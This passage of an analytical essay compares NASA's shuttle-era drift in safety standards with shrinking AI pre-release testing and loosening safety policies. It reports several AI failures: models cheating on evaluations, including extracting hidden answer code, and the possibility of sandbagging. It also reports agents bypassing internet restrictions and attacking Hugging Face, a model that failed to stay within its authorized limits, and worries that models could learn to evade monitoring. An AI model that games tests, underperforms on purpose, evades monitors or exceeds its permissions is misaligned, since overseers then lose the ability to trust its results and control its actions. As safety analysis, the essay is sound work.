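I would not rely much on the slippery slope as a general law of psychology, because the evidence about people who cheat is mixed and there is little sound evidence about the people who check them. The case for a moving baseline at NASA doesn't depend on such a law, because the agency's own review documents cited earlier acceptances as grounds for new ones.

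### What 24 safe flights can prove

Before *Challenger*, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. Suppose every flight carried the same chance of disaster, p, and the flights were independent of one another. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row is then (1 − p)²⁴. To find the highest failure rate compatible with the record at 95% confidence, set that chance equal to 5%:

(1 − p)²⁴ = 0.05

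p = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117

So 24 flights without a disaster are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 12% a flight. (Dividing three by the number of trials approximates this limit, giving 12.5% here.) The true rate may have been far lower, but engineers needed other evidence to show that, such as tests and an understanding of how the joint worked. NASA would have needed 299 safe flights in a row to lower the limit to 1% from the flight record alone.

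Feynman reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. If the engineers were right, the chance of 24 safe flights was 79%. If the managers were right, it was more than 99.9%. The two estimates differed by a factor of 1,000, but 24 safe flights were only about 1.3 times as likely under the managers' estimate, so the clean record was weak evidence for it.

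Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that the risk stayed the same. If each flight goes a little further than the last, with deeper erosion or a colder joint, then earlier flights under milder conditions put no upper limit on the risk of the newest one. One safe flight under new conditions rules out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above 95%. The two judgments reinforce each other because an organization that compares each step with the last accepted level moves into conditions it hasn't tried before, while people keep citing the record from the old conditions as though it still applied.

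### How people read a near miss

A record without disasters can still contain warnings. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley studied how people interpret them. Their participants, who included students and people from NASA and its contractors, read about a fictional manager of an unmanned spacecraft project who had made questionable decisions under time pressure. The decisions were the same in all three versions of the story, but the mission either succeeded, failed, or was saved only by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and well above the one whose mission failed.

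In another experiment, people operated a simulated Mars rover and chose whether to drive through a forecast storm or stop and wait. Those who learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive, even though everyone was given the same odds of damage. Some increase in confidence after a safe passage would be reasonable in real life, where people aren't given the correct odds, but these participants had been given them, and the earlier luck changed only how dangerous those odds felt.

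Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin later found that near misses can also make people more cautious. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012) covers hurricanes, Caribbean cruises and deep-water drilling. People took fewer precautions when they saw a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen, and more when they saw it as one that almost did. The nozzle joint on mission 51-B could be seen either way. Its secondary ring held, which looks like proof that the backup worked, but it was the only seal left after the primary ring failed.

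Some evidence suggests that whole organizations react this way too. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley analysed US airline data from 1990 to 2007 in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (2016). Airlines improved after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear warning of serious danger. This suggests that a safety team will gain little from recording an incident unless the record makes clear how close it came to causing harm.

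### Why the steps go in one direction

A moving baseline doesn't by itself explain why standards fall, because the 20% rule would equally have let the testing period grow from 100 days. William Starbuck and Frances Milliken give a reason in *Challenger: Fine-Tuning the Odds Until Something Breaks* (1988).

Starbuck and Milliken compare three theories about how one success affects the chance of another. The chance may stay the same. It may rise because people have learned something. Or it may fall because people grow confident and start to trim what now looks like unnecessary caution. After a run of successes, managers can see a safety margin as waste and look for savings, perhaps by dropping an inspection or running a part for longer. If nothing breaks, they have an argument for trimming again. Starbuck and Milliken call this fine-tuning the odds, and it can continue until a failure reveals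 where the limit was.

Relaxing safety standards in small steps can be reasonable. The original standards are often guesses, and an organization that never removed a useless test would eventually spend nearly all its time testing. But a safety team that drops a test usually can't tell how much protection it has lost, even after the next release goes smoothly.

### From laboratory participants to expert teams

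Safety teams differ from the people in most of these experiments in ways that could make them either more or less likely to accept a series of small steps. A student approving penny jars decides alone, in about six seconds, for roughly 50 cents, and can't go back to the first jar. A safety team has weeks to decide, colleagues who know the subject, and documents. Anyone on the team can look up the original testing period and raise the question with everyone else.

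Groups and paperwork also create problems that a lone student doesn't have. Each reviewer may assume that someone else has compared the plan with the original standard. Later reviewers can cite a signed approval, as happened with the O-rings, and may do so after everyone has forgotten the doubts behind it.

The cheating experiments transfer least well. The students knew they were taking money they hadn't earned, and moral disengagement explains how people live with that. Vaughan's engineers mostly believed they were doing their jobs properly, so they had little to excuse. The near-miss studies are a better match because their participants made honest judgments about risk. Some were also professionals in the relevant field, and the airline study examined companies' performance over many years.

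Even the better studies can show only that the errors are plausible in a safety team. They don't measure how often such teams make them, or how large the effect is after experts have debated a decision in a meeting. Researchers would have to follow real decisions over time and record which baseline people used.

### A model release as a test of safety

A shuttle flight ended within days, and engineers could then measure the damage. A model release has no comparable end point, because people go on using the model for months or years and may discover abilities that the testers missed. If someone used it to help develop a biological weapon, the work might take years, and investigators might never trace the weapon back to the model.

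The 24-flight calculation can take this into account. Suppose that a company makes 24 releases and sees no serious harm, but would learn of only one serious harm in five. The 12% limit then applies only to serious harm that the company would learn of. The limit on all serious harm, detected or not, is five times as high, at about 59% a release. Delay has a similar effect. If harm takes a year to appear and the company releases a model every two months, its six most recent releases have not yet produced any evidence.

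In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue that many of the most consequential AI failures look plausible, build up slowly, and are spread across software, staff and procedures rather than confined to a single bad answer. They use the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they have good reason to. Every satisfactory use raises reliance, while severe failures may be too rare to bring it back down. The paper is a perspective piece and doesn't estimate how common the problem is. It mainly concerns organizations that use AI, but a developer judging its own past releases faces the same difficulty.

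For some kinds of harm, though, a release provides far better evidence than a flight. A popular model may hold millions of conversations a day. If it gives out private data in one of every 10,000, a company with decent monitoring will soon know. Three million conversations without a particular failure would put its rate below about one in a million, provided that the monitoring reliably detects it and the conversations are representative. A developer can also withdraw a model from its own servers, whereas nobody could call back a shuttle after the boosters had lit. An uneventful release is good evidence about frequent, visible failures but poor evidence about rare or hidden ones, and companies write their capability thresholds mostly for rare, severe failures.

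The models also change from one release to the next. The shuttle flew 24 times with broadly the same booster design, but 24 AI releases may involve 24 different models, each more capable than the last. A good record with models that could not plan a cyberattack is weak evidence that the first model able to plan one will be safe.

Barkett and colleagues also argue that when a model passes its evaluations and no incident follows, developers can take this as validation of both the model and the evaluations. But there would also be no reported incident if the evaluations had missed a dangerous ability that nobody had yet exploited, or if harm had occurred without anyone connecting it to the model. They want companies to treat past deployments "as precedent rather than proof", and to produce new safety evidence for each more capable generation. That evidence has to come from testing, and a company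 under pressure to release may not want to take the time.

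## How deadlines and reporting lines shape what safety staff accept

A safety team's standards can fall without anyone ordering the team to lower them. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, argued that the ordinary wish to save money and effort is enough. He thought that investigators who looked for whoever broke a rule usually missed the pressures acting on everyone.

### Drift toward a boundary nobody can see

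Rasmussen describes work as moving within three limits: economic failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe operation. Managers move work away from economic failure by asking for efficiency, and people move it away from unacceptable workload by finding easier ways to do the job. Both pressures tend to move work toward the safety limit. People constantly try small variations in how they work, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of gas molecules, and the pressures favour the variations that save money or effort.

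People might stop short of the third edge if they could see it, but hazardous systems usually have several layers of protection, so weakening one has no visible effect. The distance to the edge also depends on what other departments have done to their layers. Suppose (with invented numbers) that three teams each run an independent safeguard on a model, and each safeguard misses 10% of dangerous requests. One request in 1,000 gets past all three. If each team saves money by letting its miss rate rise to 30%, 27 in 1,000 get through. No team can see this 27-fold increase from its own figures, which show only that its miss rate has tripled.

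Rasmussen's main example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized outside Zeebrugge in 1987. He traced the accident to decisions about ship design, harbour design, cargo, passenger numbers, scheduling and the crew's working habits. Different people made these decisions at different times, each trying to keep costs down, and none of them could see how the decisions would combine. He argued that in accidents like this, removing one "root cause" would probably only have delayed the disaster until something else set it off.

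He doubted that wider safety margins would help much, because people adapt and use them up. Safety campaigns work only as long as somebody keeps pushing them. He preferred to make the boundary visible and let people practise working near it. That is hard to do with an AI model whose dangerous abilities testers may not have found.

This kind of drift is broader than normalization of deviance because it can happen without anyone knowing about a departure. It explains why small departures keep arising and why most of them make the work cheaper or easier, while Vaughan's theory explains why people who notice them go on to approve them.

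Scott Snook, a former US Army officer, examined a coordination failure in his book *Friendly Fire* (2000). In April 1994, two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. Under the written rules, fighters had to check the area before other aircraft entered it, but helicopters had long been going in first, and their crews used a different radio frequency from the fighters. Each unit's habits suited its own work and caused no trouble on most days. Snook called this slow separation of local practice from written procedure "practical drift". It became deadly when the units suddenly had to work together, because each assumed that the others were still following the written rules.

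### How foam strikes became a maintenance problem

The loss of *Columbia*, NASA's second shuttle disaster, shows both cost pressure and drifting practice. Insulating foam covered the shuttle's external fuel tank, and the original requirements barred the tank from shedding debris that could endanger the shuttle. On *Columbia*'s first flight in 1981, debris damaged the heat-resistant tiles, and workers had to replace more than 300. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, engineers said they would have struggled to clear the flight if they had known this would happen.

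In 1983, a 19-by-12-inch piece of foam came off the space shuttle's bipod ramp, a hand-shaped wedge near where the external tank joined the orbiter. NASA logged it as an In-Flight Anomaly, which meant staff had to resolve the problem before the next launch or show that it was harmless. They closed the anomaly after repairing the orbiter's tiles. The closure documents described those repairs, but the flight review papers didn't mention fixing what had caused the foam to come off.

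By 1990, NASA was calling foam loss a "turnaround" issue, meaning a matter of repairs between flights. Foam broke off a ramp again in 1992 and caused the largest area of tile damage in shuttle history. One office then closed its anomaly as an "accepted flight risk", while another decided that the foam was not a safety issue at all. NASA defined an accepted risk as a real but tolerable threat, which is different from no safety issue, but managers increasingly confused the two.

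After foam caused heavy damage in 1997, NASA engineers spent nine flights testing thinner foam and vent holes as fixes, then closed the anomaly because foam losses had fallen to an "acceptable level". The Board pointed out that this was the level NASA had been used to before.

In a serious near miss in 1988, debris from a booster knocked a tile off *Atlantis* where there happened to be a thick aluminium plate underneath. The commander believed that without the plate, the heat of re-entry might have burned through. Mission Control asked that crew to inspect the damage with a camera on the robotic arm, but when foam hit *Columbia* in January 2003, managers declined to request pictures of the shuttle in orbit.

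### How a warning lost its urgency

NASA lost sight of the foam problem without anyone having to conceal it. The last warning before *Columbia*'s final flight came in October 2002, when a large piece of ramp foam struck one of *Atlantis*'s boosters. NASA's photo analysts recommended logging an In-Flight Anomaly, as the agency had done for every earlier ramp loss it knew about. The program's control board instead assigned the tank project an "action" to find the cause, which didn't have to be completed before the next launch. The answer was due on 5 December, after the next launch date of 10 November. The deadline later slipped until after *Columbia*'s planned return.

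At the next flight review, only two slides covered the problem. They described the tank as "safe to fly with no new concerns (and no added risk)". Two of the reasons they gave were wrong, because the ramp's design had changed since the flights they cited. The headquarters safety office also estimated that the foam had a 99% chance of staying on, but its calculation left out three known losses and counted flights without usable photographs as flights without a loss. The Board later put the chance of a loss at about 10% a flight. At that rate, flying two missions before the answer arrived meant a 19% chance of at least one more loss (1 − 0.9²).

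At the review, NASA's head of safety questioned the slides. The participants changed the label from "not a safety-of-flight issue" to "accepted risk", then approved the launch. The review papers for *Columbia* didn't mention the October strike, because the rules required a discussion only of anomalies, not of actions.

Reporting lines can hide specialists' doubts from the people above them, an effect called structural secrecy. Specialists begin with a worry and a list of things they don't know. A summary keeps the conclusion and drops most of the list, as when Thiokol's 18-page briefing on cold O-rings became a single chart. Managers then assign the problem a category, which determines who has to look at it again. People further up receive the category, and to reopen the question they would have to challenge colleagues who have already signed off.

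Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing *Columbia*'s mission, attended the October review without objecting. Five days after the foam hit *Columbia*, she looked up the review's slides and wrote that the "rationale was lousy then and still is". Her main concern was whether that rationale would support the next launch.

### The date on the screensaver

That next launch mattered because NASA had promised to deliver Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, on 19 February 2004. The White House and Congress had effectively put the agency on probation over costs and delays. The date had been realistic when managers set it in 2001, but by late 2002 meeting it required ten flights in under 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to that date. Over the previous decade, the shuttle program had also lost more than 40% of its budget and workforce.

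Managers found extra days by cutting the scope of tests, scheduling work over holidays and planning a third shift. By December they expected to be one or two months late but still kept the target. Senior officials told the Board there was no undue pressure, but the Board believed the workforce, who said there was. One employee thought people didn't want the schedule to affect their decisions but that "it probably does".

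The evidence that the schedule caused the lenient treatment of the October strike is circumstantial. The managers knew that a delay past early December would keep a station crew in orbit beyond its 180-day limit. But the Board cites no record of anyone giving the schedule as a reason for choosing "action" over "anomaly", and it concluded only that the deadline "may well have subtly influenced" the decision.

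*Columbia* closely resembled *Challenger*. NASA had again cited safe flights as evidence that the hardware was safe. In 1986 the shuttle program manager had told the Rogers Commission about foam strikes as an example of how well NASA handled risk. But Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching *Challenger*, whereas foam led to no comparable confrontation before *Columbia*'s launch. The Board also found that NASA had failed to follow its own rules on foam, so *Columbia* fits less neatly with Vaughan's picture of people who followed procedure. Warwick reported that Hal Gehman, the Board's chairman, blamed the accident on the loss of NASA's "system of checks and balances", and that the Board wanted an independent engineering authority.

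### Thirty-three studies, mostly second-hand

Two NASA accidents are too few to establish how common normalization of deviance is. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) covers 33 studies of it in high-risk industries, found by searching four databases. Fourteen concerned healthcare, and most of the others covered oil and gas, chemicals, rail, aviation and similar fields.

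Several themes recurred across the studies, including production pressure, leadership, workplace culture and the absence of bad consequences. Production pressure appeared in 11 of the 14 healthcare papers. Growing used to risk appeared in only three of the healthcare papers, but in eight of the nine papers from the energy and process industries. Some of the best evidence came from Australian railways, where researchers observed and interviewed drivers. Drivers had gradually changed how they interpreted signals so that trains could move faster, and on some journeys they saw caution signals the whole way.

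Most of the other evidence is weaker. Twenty-one of the studies used secondary data, and another seven were based on case studies. Sedlar and colleagues didn't grade the studies' quality, and only one of them coded the texts. They call their model of the process preliminary and untested. They also searched for papers using the name of the phenomenon, so they were unlikely to find organizations where deviations stayed harmless or staff corrected them. The review is a good guide to what researchers think drives normalization, but it can't show how often normalization occurs or how much a given amount of schedule pressure adds to it.

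Barkett and colleagues overstate what the review supports. They cite it as consistent evidence, in every sector examined, of four mechanisms, but two of these, structural secrecy and the erosion of independent oversight, are not among the review's seven components.

### Where AI safety staff stand

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies have the same problem with reporting lines as NASA. Safety researchers, product teams and executives have different information and incentives, so a test result can be on file without affecting the release. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, similarly find "no bad news" cultures and constant rush work throughout the technology industry. Both groups base their arguments on past disasters and public material.

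Safety staff usually have a formal role as advisers while somebody else decides, as with OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. In September 2024, OpenAI announced that a safety committee of its board could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. That power is an effective check only if the committee hears about a concern before someone lower in the reporting line has summarized it as settled.

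Barkett and colleagues think the burden of proof has moved onto those who argue for caution, as it did on the night before the *Challenger* launch. The burden falls on testers if a company requires stronger safeguards only after tests show a dangerous capability, but on those who want to release if it requires them until tests rule the capability out. Anthropic took the second approach in May 2025, when it applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. So the shift is not universal, at least in formal decisions.

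Several people who left OpenAI in 2024 described the pressure from inside. Jan Leike, who had co-led its team on controlling future, more capable systems, wrote that May that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do. Greg Brockman, its president, added that it was fine if meeting the company's safety bar delayed releases. In June, the former researcher Daniel Kokotajlo accused OpenAI of racing recklessly, and the company answered that it was proud of its safety record. William Saunders, another former researcher, told a Senate subcommittee in September that OpenAI had repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigour in testing.

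More recent statements focus more on pressures that no single company controls. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, warned in January 2025 that even a developer that wanted to be responsible could face rivals who cut corners to catch up. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote when he resigned in February 2026 that people there constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. Anthropic thanked him for his work and noted that he had not been its head of safety.

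These people knew the companies well, and some of them gave up a lot to speak. But unhappy employees who leave are more likely to publish a statement than contented ones who stay. The statements are good evidence of production pressure but much weaker evidence of normalization, because they seldom identify a particular standard, who knowingly deviated from it, and which later decision relied on that deviation. The security warnings that OpenAI employees gave in 2026 are more specific.

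### Is departing from procedure often sensible?

Rasmussen's work suggests that not every departure from procedure is a warning sign. He observed that people almost never follow rules to the letter, which is why civil servants can go on strike by doing exactly what the rules require. People write procedures with one task in mind, but workers handle several at once. He thought that even nuclear plant operators' violations often looked quite rational given their workload. Sedlar and colleagues describe clinicians who skip steps to spare patients discomfort, and firefighters who say that full protective gear slows down a rescue. An AI tester who drops a test that has duplicated another for two years may be helping the company.

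I think the objection is right about most departures from rules. The deciding factor is whether the people who adapt a rule can see the results. A nurse who finds a faster way to lay out equipment will soon know if it causes trouble, but a team that drops one of several overlapping safeguards may not find out for years. The tester's shortcut is therefore easier to defend if somebody has checked that the other test catches the same failures.

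### Does drift only show up afterwards?

The other objection is that any disaster looks like the result of a long decline once people know it happened. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who are told the outcome of a historical event rate that outcome as more likely than people who aren't told. Investigators also choose organizations to study because they had accidents. Barkett and colleagues concede that the three disasters they study show how the process works but not how often it ends in failure.

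The foam record partly supports this. The Board lists six ramp losses before *Columbia*'s last flight, but NASA had noticed only four of them at the time. Investigators found the other two when they reviewed old film. A 1990 study by Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fishback had estimated the risk of losing a shuttle through tile failure at about 1 in 1,000 per flight, with debris responsible for about 40% of that risk. On those figures, the chance that debris damage to the tiles would destroy a shuttle in 113 flights was only about 4%. The study covered the tiles, whereas the foam broke the leading edge of *Columbia*'s wing, but a manager who read it in 2002 could reasonably have felt reassured.

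Some of the drift was measurable before anyone knew the outcome. Sedlar and colleagues describe an analysis in which the number of anomalies reported on shuttle missions fell in the years before each disaster. The analysts attribute the fall mostly to people no longer regarding the problems as anomalies, although fixing problems would also reduce the count. In October 2002, people could already see that the requirements barred dangerous debris, that engineers didn't know why the ramp foam was coming off, and that their answer was due after the next launch.

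## Safety testing in less time

Outsiders can't see most of an AI company's internal standards, but they sometimes learn how long it tested a model before release. According to press reports, OpenAI took six months to test GPT-4, spent a single week testing GPT-4o for the most serious risks in 2024, and gave some testers only days with o3 in 2025. The reported times get shorter, as in the earlier invented example, but they measure different things, and OpenAI says it can now test faster.

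### What testers do with the time

A testing period usually includes automated evaluations, in which the model attempts a fixed set of tasks and a computer scores the results. METR used 170 tasks to test GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, in November 2025. Testing usually also includes red teaming, in which experts try to draw harmful behaviour out of the model by hand. For GPT-4o, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages and tried successive versions of the model.

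Other organizations run their own tests. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside assessments of deception, cyberattacks, laboratory planning and other areas, and gave the testers early versions of the model and versions with fewer safeguards. Reviewers then have to read the results and advise on release.

A shorter schedule has little effect on automated tests, because a company can run them in parallel on more computers. It does the most harm to work in which each step depends on the result of the previous one. For example, a tester notices something odd, designs a follow-up test, and perhaps retrains the model to see how much further it can go. If the company then adds a safeguard, someone has to test that too. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing, according to Windows Central.

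Fine-tuning, the extra training that testers use to bring out hidden abilities, seems to have been one of the first parts of testing to be cut. OpenAI had committed to specialized tests for misuse such as developing biological weapons, which need custom data, fine-tuning and outside experts. But the Financial Times found that it had done this only for older, less capable models, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The safety report for o3-mini said that GPT-4o could solve a particular biological task after fine-tuning, but gave no such result for newer models. OpenAI replied that fine-tuning is not a standard requirement and that it follows best practice and documents what it does.

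Reviewers come last, so any earlier delay leaves them less time. Before GPT-4o's release, OpenAI's testers warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse their results.

### From six months to a few days

The best-documented case is GPT-4o, which gave OpenAI its first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework. In a July 2024 Washington Post report, reprinted in the Sun Journal, three unnamed people familiar with the matter said safety staff had felt pressed to hurry through the new tests to meet a May launch date set by the company's leaders. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began.

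OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, denied that the company had cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A representative of the testing team, who also spoke anonymously, said that one week had been enough for the tests, though the timing was "squeezed". Both sides agree that testing took a week but disagree about whether that was enough. Fortune (2024) later reported nine days, also citing unnamed sources.

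Each figure covers only part of the testing. OpenAI says its external red teaming of GPT-4o ran from early March to late June 2024, so outside testers had roughly ten weeks before the launch and continued for about six weeks after it. Some of the later work probably concerned multimedia features, which the company held back at first. The single week covered the tests for catastrophic risk, which staff had rehearsed so that they could start as soon as they received the model.

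The evidence about o3 is less direct. On 11 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days for their evaluations. The report cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary by Investing.com. Some testers had less than a week. OpenAI (2025) published the o3 system card five days after the report, so some testers may have had a little more time. In the press accounts, OpenAI defended its methods but did not say how long testers had.

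The most precise record comes from METR, an outside evaluator, which describes its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as taking two weeks. Its log shows that some of that time went on waiting and repeating work. METR received an early version on 4 November 2025 and a second on 7 November, but learned only on 11 November that the second was to count as final. On 12 November it was told that a bug might have affected that version's results and that it should ideally rerun its tests. METR collected its main results after this notice and sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November.

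When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it listed the access it received but not how long it had.

| Model and release | Reported time | What the figure covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Six months | Testing as a whole | Financial Times, as summarized by The Decoder |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | One week | Tests for catastrophic risk | Unnamed staff; an OpenAI representative confirmed it (Sun Journal) |
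| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Nine days | Safety testing by staff | Unnamed sources (Fortune) |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Early March to late June | External red teaming | System card (OpenAI) |
| o3, April 2025 | Days | Access for staff and outside groups | Eight unnamed people (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*) |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | Two weeks | One outside evaluation | Dated log (METR) |
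| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | No duration given | One outside evaluation | Published summary (METR) |

These figures measure different things, so they don't establish a trend. The six months for GPT-4 included time that OpenAI spent making the model safer as well as testing it. The figure for o3 is how long some people had access, and the whole testing programme may have been much longer. GPT-4o had months of external red teaming but a week of catastrophic-risk tests. A fair comparison would need the same measure for every model, such as the number of days between completing the final version and deciding to release it. OpenAI hasn't published those numbers.

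The record also covers only one developer. It has no comparable figures for Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and none from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release. The two METR entries leave out its evaluations of other OpenAI models, including o3 and GPT-5. The figures support only the narrower claim that OpenAI has more than once allowed about a week or less for important tests of a major model, and that people who did the testing thought this was too short.

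### Did the short schedule become the standard?

Nobody seems to have written down a minimum testing period. OpenAI's framework lists capabilities to test for and safeguards to apply, but it does not specify how long testing should last, and the company had not promised to repeat the six months it spent testing GPT-4. A shorter period therefore did not in itself depart from a stated standard.

The closest thing to a standard came after GPT-4o, when Held said OpenAI had committed to allocating more time in future. If some o3 testers later had less than a week, the company seems to have broken that commitment, at least for them. But the commitment was vague, and OpenAI could answer that it covered the process as a whole.

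Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro describes a different kind of time limit, on how long a test result stays valid. The company sets warning levels below its capability thresholds. If a model stays under a warning level, the company assumes that models developed before the next regular round of testing won't reach the threshold either. This rule makes it reasonable to test some releases lightly, provided that capabilities don't jump between rounds.

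In April 2024, the testing team's representative discussed the short schedule for testing GPT-4o with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. They agreed on a fallback plan. If the evaluations turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. This was a sensible precaution, but it also meant that leaders had considered the tight schedule in advance and accepted it, much as NASA's managers did when they signed a waiver. No similar account exists of how OpenAI set the schedule for o3.

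The series offers the least evidence on the fourth question, whether the accepted level became the baseline for the next decision. No public document cites GPT-4o's week of testing as a reason for giving o3's testers only days. The OpenAI representative recalled the team saying "Let's not do it again," which suggests the company had not come to see one week as normal.

The *Financial Times*' sources gave a simpler explanation, that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with competitors such as Meta, Google and xAI. That pressure could have shortened each schedule independently, and people at OpenAI could have regretted each one afterwards. The figures are consistent with norm drift but don't establish normalization of deviance. The planning documents for o3 could establish it if they showed somebody defending the schedule by arguing that GPT-4o had needed only a week.

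### Can automation replace the missing weeks?

OpenAI's main defence is that it can now do more testing in a week than it used to. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said automated tests gave the company a good balance between speed and thoroughness. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, OpenAI also pointed to its testing of "near final" models, which lets the work start before training ends. A former technical employee called it bad practice to rely on tests of versions that were still changing, but OpenAI said they were almost identical to the versions it released.

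The defence has some merit. To find out whether GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had cheated on its tasks, METR had a monitor based on GPT-5 read 385 test runs. The monitor flagged 27, and people who checked those found 14 real cases of cheating. Checking only the flagged runs left people with 93% fewer to read. In an earlier trial, a similar monitor had caught 95% of known examples of cheating.

Testers also worry about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. This is harder to detect, and the monitor did worse at it. The monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging in the model's written reasoning. It flagged seven of the new transcripts, and all seven were false alarms. METR found no sign of sandbagging but warned that its sample was small.

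How much automation would have to speed up testing depends on how long dangerous abilities take to find. Suppose, purely for illustration, that testers have an even chance of finding a particular ability within 60 days, and that their chance of finding it is the same on each day. In seven days they would find it with probability

1 − 0.5^(7/60) ≈ 0.08

or about 8%. If automation made the search five times as fast, the chance would rise to 33%. It would have to make the search almost nine times as fast to restore the even chance. That may be realistic for abilities that a standard test can detect. It is a much bigger demand when the testers first have to think of the right test.

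Running its automated tests for more days would not obviously have helped METR assess GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR was trying to estimate the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that the model could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considered neither figure robust. To judge the risk, it relied instead on other test scores from OpenAI and on the general trend in AI progress, and concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

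A better argument for short pre-release periods is that testing can continue all the time. METR credited OpenAI with closely monitoring its models during use by its own staff, which had revealed incidents, and took this as a reassuring sign that the company would also detect more serious misbehaviour. It added that a traditional pre-release test could not confirm that models weren't simply learning to evade the monitoring, because that would require deep access to the company's internal systems. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) also favour continuous automated monitoring, since an assessment can become misleading within days or weeks. But they would combine it with periodic deep assessments, so a company that used monitoring as a reason to drop those would be following only half of their proposal.

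### How reliance on AI could lower the standard

Automation might also weaken the tests themselves. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Stephen Barrett, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines a safety case that Google DeepMind published for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In this one, Google DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developer didn't intend.

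The reviewers describe one way a model used inside the company could lead to harm without any scheming. Teams begin by using AI for low-risk work such as documentation and routine software tests. The AI does well, so they give it more freedom and check it less. Later they hand over work that senior engineers used to do and gradually reduce their supervision. In the end, the staff no longer understand their own systems well enough to notice when something has gone wrong.

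This is close to Vaughan's sequence, because people use each uneventful step to justify the next. It also explains how an automated test programme could get worse while its schedule and reported results stayed the same. If people reread a tenth of the automated judgments this year and a hundredth next year, they will find fewer errors even if the judgments contain just as many.

The reviewers call the scenario "highly plausible" where robust oversight is missing. They base this judgment on drift in older industries and did not observe the scenario at Google DeepMind. They had little contact with the company and couldn't tell whether it had used the safety case in its decision to deploy the model. The review is a reason to ask what people still check by hand, but it isn't evidence that people have stopped checking.

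For its 2025 evaluation, METR obtained OpenAI's assurance that the company was not relying on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for critical safety or evaluation work, but METR didn't verify this. METR itself used one OpenAI model to look for misbehaviour by another.

The review also suggests how long a careful outside check takes. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months in total, to complete one round of comments on one argument. The reviewers acknowledge that companies under commercial pressure would want a faster process, and leave open whether one is possible.

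### When OpenAI stopped

Several of OpenAI's decisions in 2026 show that it was not ruled entirely by its schedule. In August it announced that, after the Hugging Face breach, it had paused some of its reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks. Axios reported that the pause applied to models OpenAI was preparing for release. The company also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

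In September OpenAI went further and paused other training and testing in which its most capable models used software tools. Press Trust of India attributed the pause to an agent that had bypassed internet restrictions during a training run on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

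Later that month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do.

OpenAI gave up a planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model failed the company's own tests. This is better evidence than the pauses that testing still matters at OpenAI. Both pauses followed incidents that were hard to ignore, and even an organization with drifting standards may react to those, as the airlines did after obvious near misses. NASA, by contrast, imposed a launch constraint after mission 51-B and then waived it for every later flight. However, the reports don't include how long OpenAI tested the model, and a short test is most likely to catch a fault that shows up repeatedly.

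The September pause also shows why adding weeks of testing is no longer a simple remedy. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation of their cyber abilities. Testing models like these for longer means that the test environment has to contain them for longer.

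## Thresholds and commitments rewritten

A test result matters only if a company compares it with a threshold and acts on the comparison. A company can therefore loosen its policy without changing its tests. It can reword the threshold so that fewer models reach it, accept weaker evidence that a model is still below it, or do less when a model reaches it. Anthropic has done all three since 2023, usually with a published reason, and it has also tightened its policy several times.

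### Three days late

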